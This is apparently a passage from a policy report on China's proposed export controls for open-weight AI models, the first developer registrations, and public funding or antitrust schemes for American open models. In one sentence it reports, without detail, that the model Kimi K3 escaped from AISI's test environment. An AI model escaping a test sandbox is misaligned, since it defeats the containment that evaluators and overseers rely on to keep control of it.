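The ministry says automatic licensing would "basically" let companies export as soon as they file. It presents this as support for open source, and says most AI technology could still be exported freely. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes none of the limits a licensing system would normally include, such as grounds for refusal. The government has good reason to keep its promise, since open weights have won Chinese companies users and trust abroad. It also wants to promote AI in developing countries, and offers extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

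The Straits Times says the draft would probably hamper development, because Chinese companies are training ever larger models. Ryan Etzcorn of the consulting firm Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the proposal was "more than routine maintenance". According to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees it as a response to Western governments' own demands for control over key technologies. He thinks it aims to better regulate access to Chinese technology.

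Colville takes a position between these two, asking whether automatic licensing will be little more than extra paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports Colville's warning that compliance could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies. A ministry spokesperson promised "immediate clearance" on filing, but Colville said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. Akin also notes that the ministry has not published all the details.

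The draft gives every restricted model a route to publication, whatever its size, so the claim that it would end large open releases goes too far. The American AI Diffusion Rule was more permissive. It exempted published weights altogether, because the bureau that wrote it judged open models to be behind closed ones. China is drafting its rule while its own companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and it still proposes to let them keep publishing.

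Until October 2026, this catalogue did not require a developer to tell the ministry before uploading a model with three trillion parameters. The draft's automatic licence would still give officials advance notice of a release and a legal procedure that they could slow down, including for only one company or one kind of model. The ministry has not answered the important question of whether officials could refuse or delay an automatic licence.

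An ordinary licence would take much longer. China's regulations on technology trade give officials 30 working days to decide on an application and another 15 to check the contract and issue the licence. In those nine weeks or so, the closed frontier would rise by about 2.4 points at Epoch AI's rate. The procedure also suits open weights poorly because it is designed for contracts with a known buyer. Anyone can obtain published weights, so cautious officials might refuse a licence for the same reason that American officials would have refused one under the AI Diffusion Rule.

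The government's purpose is another source of doubt. According to ChinaTalk, the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property, while those on hacking and training data mainly protect state security. An automatic licence for open releases would do little to protect intellectual property, since publication gives the weights to every foreign competitor. The controls would protect it better when a foreign company tries to buy a Chinese developer. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk expects the new rules to bring similar deals under export control. If the rules mainly target company sales and private transfers, the promise to open-source developers is easier to believe.

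### The first registrations

DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered within a week of the announcement. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that they then completed open-source releases and licensed their technology abroad. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, released the news on the evening of 22 October. The next day, MiniMax confirmed to Reuters that it had registered some recent and some forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

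Registration therefore took these companies six days at most. A delay that long would set an open-weight model back only about 0.2 points against the closed frontier, and there may have been no delay, since a company can register while it finishes other work. Yuyuan Tantian presented the registrations as proof that companies had a clear and predictable way to comply. As a state outlet, it had reason to choose examples that went well and leave out companies that were still waiting. A quick registration is also weak evidence of how quickly officials would issue licences.

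DeepSeek registered even though none of its models exceeded two trillion parameters or 10^26 FLOP. MiniMax registered too, though it is not on ChinaTalk's list of very large models or its list of companies close to the thresholds. Both companies may have expected the ranking test or one of the draft's entries on AI agents to apply, or they may have registered to be safe. If developers read the draft this cautiously, it will affect more models than those above its numerical thresholds.

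Investors seemed relieved. After months of decline, MiniMax's shares rose by nearly 17 per cent on 23 October and those of Z.ai, which trades as Zhipu, by more than 8 per cent, according to the World Journal. The reports did not mention Z.ai, so investors may have concluded that the rules would be mild for the whole industry. But share prices are weak evidence of how the rules would affect free downloads, because they reflect expected income from abroad, much of which comes from online services that the draft would not restrict.

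### Publishing early or staying small

The exemption for technology that is already public gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final rule. The more they trust the automatic licence, the weaker that reason is. If approval really takes a day, a developer gains almost nothing by rushing and may damage its reputation by releasing an unfinished model. If it expects a refusal, or fears that its model will fall under the hacking ban, early publication could be its only chance to release the model. The incentive is therefore strongest for the models that officials would most want to stop. Registration reduces this problem a little, because the ministry learns of a planned release beforehand.

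Releases since October do not show a clear rush. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, four months after Kimi K3. Its previous releases had come about six months apart, but an upgrade normally takes less time than a new flagship, so the shorter interval does not by itself suggest a rush. If Kimi K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as Kimi K3, it has more than two trillion parameters, and neither the draft, which was already out, nor the registration duty prevented a release of that size.

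Z.ai had the most to gain from a quick release, because GLM-5.5 is above the two-trillion threshold, but it missed the launch reportedly planned for November. A developer can use the exemption only if it finishes training its model in time.

A company could instead keep its next model below two trillion parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, it could do this by using fewer experts while leaving the number of active parameters unchanged. Going from 2.4 trillion parameters to just under two trillion would remove about 17 per cent of them. The smaller model would have less room to store knowledge, but training it would take almost as much computing per token. ChinaTalk warns that developers could exploit the size test in this way.

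If the automatic licence works as promised, developers would gain little by keeping their models small, since they would avoid only a filing. A smaller model might still need a licence if it ranked highly. Alibaba's plan for models of five to ten trillion parameters suggests the company expects to gain more from larger models than from easier exports, although it announced the plan a month before the draft appeared.

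It is too early to tell whether developers are making models smaller to stay below the draft's two-trillion-parameter threshold, because they choose a model's size before the main stage of training, which can take months. GLM-5.4 is well below the threshold, but Z.ai built it on a model it already had. A group of new Chinese models just under two trillion parameters in 2027 would be much better evidence that the draft had influenced model size.

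The simplest way to avoid the controls is not to publish the weights. A developer needs no export licence if it serves a restricted model only through an app or API from servers in China. The draft therefore adds a small administrative reason for a company to keep its best model closed if it is already tempted to do so for the revenue.

### Weaker hacking skills and withheld weights

Chinese developers became more cautious after the draft appeared. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are worse at offensive hacking and better at cyber defence. Alibaba also kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private. In these cases, the companies limited what they released rather than delaying it.

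The draft gives developers a clear motive for the cuts. They can't reduce a finished model's parameter count without changing it substantially, but they can train it to refuse hacking requests or to be worse at hacking. If this keeps the model out of the prohibited category, the developer can still use the automatic licence. Ding and Anderson link the cuts to the proposed ban, but quote no company that gives the ban as its reason.

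The dates are compatible with this explanation but don't prove it. Tencent released Hy4 in early November, about three weeks after the draft. That was long enough for some extra safety training, but not to remove hacking material from the original training text and retrain a large model. However, the ministry says it consulted leading companies before it published the draft, so Tencent and Moonshot may have known about the planned rules well before 16 October.

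The best reason to doubt that the draft was the main cause is that Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, spent two weeks reviewing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the announcement, when no export rule was public. Z.ai may also have heard about the government's plans early, but the danger it described was real enough to justify the review without them.

By November, developers also had other reasons for caution. CrowdStrike had reported that hackers were using DeepSeek's model, and Kimi K3 had escaped from AISI's test environment. Early that month, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. A commission official said the government intended to build security into the development process. A company preparing for those standards would have reason to reduce its models'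 hacking skills even if it exported nothing.

Comparing the Chinese and foreign versions of a model would help to separate these causes. If Tencent offered customers in China a version of Hy4 with full hacking skills and published only a weaker one, the export proposal would be the likely reason. If both versions were equally weak, domestic standards or general concern about misuse would better explain the reduced skills. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Bloomberg that the Chinese government increasingly regards its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets. That would be a reason to keep strong versions in China, but neither Tencent nor Moonshot is known to have done so.

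The draft is a weaker explanation for Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights. The company could have published a restricted model after registering it, as DeepSeek and MiniMax did, and even under the final rule it could expect an automatic licence. Alibaba had also kept the weights of an earlier flagship, Qwen3-Max, private in 2025, a year before the announcement. Its wish to sell access to its best models is enough to explain both decisions. The draft may have made the later decision easier, particularly if Alibaba was unsure how officials would treat the model's remaining hacking skills.

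### After the comments closed

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes it as a proposal, though the law firm may have written the article earlier. The registration duty continues until the final version takes effect.

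The previous revision gives a rough idea of the timetable. The ministry published a draft on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The final announcement followed 194 days later, on 15 July, and took effect the same day. If the AI rules took as long, they would come into force at the end of April 2027, possibly without a transition period. They could easily take longer, because the catalogue has not covered model weights before and the ministry still has to explain how automatic licensing would work.

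On that timetable, Z.ai and Moonshot might publish their next flagships under different rules. If GLM-5.5 came out in the first quarter of 2027, Z.ai would only have to register it. Moonshot's Kimi K4, which one source expects around the middle of the year, would need an automatic licence if it were at least as large as Kimi K3. If Moonshot launched Kimi K4 as an online service and applied at the same time to publish the weights, the time between the launch and the release of the weights would give outsiders their first measure of how quickly the licence is granted.

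## Public funding and donated computing for open models

Export licences and safety tests affect models that a company has already paid to train. Governments can also act earlier by paying for the training or supplying the chips. The Trump administration promised such help in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), and Switzerland has trained an open model on a public supercomputer.

### What the Action Plan promised

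America's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, argues that open models could become worldwide standards in business and research, which would give them "geostrategic value" (FedScoop, 2025). It leaves the decision to publish weights to developers and asks the government to create a "supportive environment".

The plan's most concrete proposal is to create spot and forward markets for computing, like those for oil or wheat. A start-up that needs thousands of chips for two months often has to sign a long contract with a large cloud company, which few start-ups can afford. With a forward contract, a developer could fix the price of chip time months ahead and borrow against a known cost.

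On 14 August 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, announced a joint project with Nvidia to help the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, build fully open models for scientists. NSF contributes $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. A year later, NSF announced $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs. That money goes to coordination, staff training and teaching. The hubs need universities, states and companies to contribute most of the machines.

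In July 2026 the Department of Energy announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific work that the start-up Arcee AI will train. Government scientists will supply research material and test the results, but Arcee AI has to find the computing power itself (Arcee AI, 2026). None of these programmes creates the market that the plan recommended.

### Apertus and the Swiss supercomputer

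Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus on 2 September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, say they trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The formula 6ND gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The team's own count is slightly higher, at 6.74 × 10^24, or about two thirds of the European threshold. Unlike most Chinese developers, the team published its training code and the scripts that rebuild its training data. Before the release, it checked by hand whether the model would help with weapons and other dangers, and found nothing it thought justified a delay.

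The supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 Nvidia chips, and training Apertus used up to 4,096 of them. At the top speed the team reports, those chips would process 15 trillion tokens in about 59 days. The team considers 90 days realistic, allowing for failures and restarts.

Some of the lost time came from using a machine built for many kinds of science. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, describe slow storage, a faulty chip driver and operating system crashes. Preparing the text slowed the file system for other researchers, and the project's web requests looked like an attack to internet providers. But the centre could lend the project extra chips as its release deadline approached. This is direct evidence that public computing sped up an open release, though Coles and colleagues don't say by how many days.

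Apertus had four million downloads in its first year, but weaknesses on key tasks kept it from competing with the leading models, according to Ibrahim's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026). A shortage of computing can't be the main reason. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than Apertus required, and Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 less than five months after Apertus appeared.

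Moonshot's mixture-of-experts design got more out of each operation. The Swiss team also had goals that Moonshot did not, so it gave about 40 per cent of the training text to languages other than English and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even when older collections already contained their text. Open projects also lack the everyday feedback that large companies collect from users, which Blick's *Apertus 2.0* identifies as a disadvantage. Since September 2026, people who use Apertus through the Swiss company Proton's assistant have been able to opt in to sharing their chats with the researchers.

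The team is now training Apertus 2.0, due in 2027, which Blick describes as the largest model the team can train on its own machines. Using all of Alps for 90 days, at the efficiency achieved on the first model, would provide about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as the largest Chinese training runs, but the centre would have to stop much other research. A training run on only 4,096 chips would still pass the European threshold in about 134 days.

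### Olmo and the grant to Ai2

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025. The largest version has 32 billion parameters and, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, was trained on 6.1 trillion tokens of text. That implies about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, less than a fifth of Apertus's total. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), calls an updated version the best fully open model of its size. The other models in its comparison had up to 70 billion parameters and were well short of the frontier.

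The NSF and Nvidia grant probably did little to speed up the release of Olmo 3. Ai2 trained the model on 1,024 H100 chips over about 56 days, while Nvidia's contribution consists of newer B300 systems, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA & NSF to Build Fully Open AI Models for Science*. Ai2 also announced the grant only three months before the release, when it must already have done much of the preparation.

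The five-year grant did not keep the team together either. In March 2026, Ai2's chief executive, one of Olmo's two leaders and several colleagues left for Microsoft, and Ai2 cut its work on open models, as 陳 reports in *開源AI在美國涼了！Ai2大砍投入資金 核心團隊幾乎全員投奔微軟*. Ai2's chairman said a nonprofit funded by charity could hardly compete with companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model. Ai2's main funder, a foundation set up from the estate of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, had also replaced general yearly support with grants for specific proposals, and it preferred those with clear scientific uses. Ai2 promised to finish the NSF project.

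### Nvidia's Nemotron and the reasons a chip seller gives models away

Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, about 170 times the value of the Ai2 grant. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* takes the figure from a company filing. In March 2026, Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super, which has 128 billion parameters. On Artificial Analysis's index, it scored just above OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was then seven months old, and about level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Qwen3.5 122B, a Chinese model of similar size, scored higher. By December, the leading American open-weight model came from Amazon.

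So a large budget has not yet put Nvidia in the lead, though most of the five years remain. The company has also invested in the open-weight start-ups Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. In October 2026 it pledged another $1 billion for American science. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*, expects that pledge to tie a generation of researchers to Nvidia's hardware and software.

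This generosity makes commercial sense because models and chips are complements, so when one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Anyone who runs a free model has to rent or own chips. Nvidia optimises Nemotron for its own products, which gives users a reason not to switch to a competitor such as Huawei. According to MacCarthy (2026), Nvidia also helped to win an exemption for open-weight models from the White House's testing programme.

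A company that sells access to models has a reason to keep the weights private, because publishing them creates competitors for its own service. DeepSeek charges $0.28 per million tokens for one of its open-weight models, while the cheapest outside host charges $0.18, or 36 per cent less, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Meta faced the same problem once it began selling access to its best models. A chipmaker, by contrast, earns money whichever host the customer picks, because every host needs chips to serve the model.

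Nvidia's motive is a limited basis for public policy. The company gains almost as much from a Chinese open-weight model that runs on its chips as from an American one, and it has no obvious reason to care whether the model leads the field or is merely popular.

### What a frontier-scale open model would cost

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (February 2026) estimates that training Olmo 3.1 cost about $2.75 million, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Apertus took around 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at the same price. The last two rows of this table scale those two runs up in proportion to FLOP.

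| Training run | FLOP | Chip-hours, million | Rental, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 | 2.75 |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.7 × 10^24 | 6 | 12 |
| As large as the biggest Chinese runs | 2 × 10^25 | 18–23 | 36–47 |
| At the threshold of the American state laws | 10^26 | 89–117 | 178–235 |

On paper, the $152 million for Ai2 would rent enough chips for three or four training runs as large as the biggest Chinese ones, but not for one run at 10^26 FLOP. In practice it would pay for fewer, because the table leaves out salaries, data, failed experiments and most of the post-training that leading models now need. Very large mixture-of-experts models are also harder to train efficiently than Olmo or Apertus. If all this tripled the cost, one model on the Chinese scale would take between $108 million and $141 million, most of the five-year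 grant, and another developer would probably release a better model within months.

Nvidia could pay for many such models, while a start-up might be able to pay for only one. Mint reports that Arcee AI put much of its remaining cash into a 33-day training run in late 2025. For most public programmes, the difficulty is continuing to pay for new models while keeping staff whom Microsoft would like to hire.

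Public money has done more to increase the variety of open models than to speed up releases near the frontier. Apertus would not exist without Alps, and researchers can inspect Apertus and Olmo far more thoroughly than Kimi K3. But neither Apertus nor Olmo shortened the release lag, because stronger open-weight models were already available.

### Antitrust protection in return for open weights

The developers of the best American models keep them closed. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* introduces an October 2026 proposal by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer to get some of these models published without a subsidy. Congress would give closed developers the antitrust protection, or safe harbour, they want for cooperating on security. Any company that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk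 evaluation.

The schedule matters because American open releases have been occasional and voluntary. A hospital or software firm that builds on one can't know whether there will be a successor, so it may choose Qwen instead. The Manhattan Institute also complains that, among models above 20 billion parameters on Hugging Face, 81 per cent of Chinese releases use one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29 per cent of American ones.

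Antitrust officials doubt that the companies need protection from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. The department and the commission have said since 2014 that companies can usually share technical information about cyberattacks. If developers can already work together against theft and distillation, they would gain very little from the protection in exchange for giving up valuable weights.

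The protection would be worth more to companies that want to agree on slowing development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such an agreement as competitors restricting output, and that existing safe harbours cover only part of the risk. But Congress would be letting the largest closed developers decide together how fast to compete, a sort of power Ferguson objects to. The open releases would partly compensate the public if they were good enough to put pressure on prices.

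That is difficult to arrange. The Manhattan Institute wants models that can beat the Chinese alternatives, are safe to publish and don't threaten their developers' intellectual property, and it admits that the range is narrow. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure. To beat it that day, a closed developer would have had to publish a model about as good as one launched within the previous three months, while that model was probably still bringing in substantial revenue. If the developer had waited six months before publishing, its model would have been about as far behind as Amazon's Ergo.

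Waiting longer would protect revenue but make the models less useful. *Position* (2025) proposes a cheaper rule requiring leading laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their frontier models after a set delay. These would help safety researchers but, like Muse Glimmer, would be too small to compete with Kimi K3.

Safety concerns narrow the range further. A model strong enough to beat Kimi K3.1 Pro may have hacking skills that its developer can't remove or reliably block. The independent evaluation should stop such a release, but the company would then miss its scheduled date, so everyone involved has a reason to pass the model. A workable law would have to let a company skip a release after a failed evaluation without losing its protection, while preventing it from failing models on purpose. Publishing the weights would also undermine the companies' efforts to prevent distillation.

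### Paying for models on delivery

Hedlin's September 2026 plan has a similar aim but relies on cash. He wants the government to make an advance market commitment, in which it would set performance and safety standards and then pay American developers that publish open-weight models meeting them. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. He thinks the fund would need tens of billions of dollars.

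Such a payment mainly has to make up for the sales a developer loses over several generations of models by giving them away. That is why it is so much larger than the computing costs in the table above, where even $10 billion is more than 200 times the rental for a run as large as the biggest Chinese ones. A promise that large might also persuade investors to lend the money for training, which would help start-ups that can't wait until delivery to be paid.

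If the government set the performance standard as a fixed score and a company took 18 months to reach it, the best closed models would gain about 21 points on Epoch AI's index in the meantime, and taxpayers would buy an outdated model. A standard based on the gap to the best closed model on the day the open model is released would avoid this and reward speed. It would also pressure developers to rush their safety tests, as the Manhattan Institute's schedule would.

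The Manhattan Institute's plan relies on closed developers, which could release models sooner because they have already trained them. But these developers would lose the most by publishing and could decline the protection. Hedlin's plan would instead pay companies that already want to publish, though they are further from the frontier. He suggests two ways to help them catch up. Government agencies that need to adapt models or run them on their own machines could favor secure American open-weight models, which would give these companies steady income. Closed developers could also sell distillation rights, so that an American open-weight company could legally train on the answers of the best closed models.

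A company that sold these rights would help create a nearly free substitute for its own product, so it would probably ask a high price or insist on a long delay before publication. Public money could cover the price, but a long delay would defeat the purpose if Moonshot or Z.ai published a better model first.
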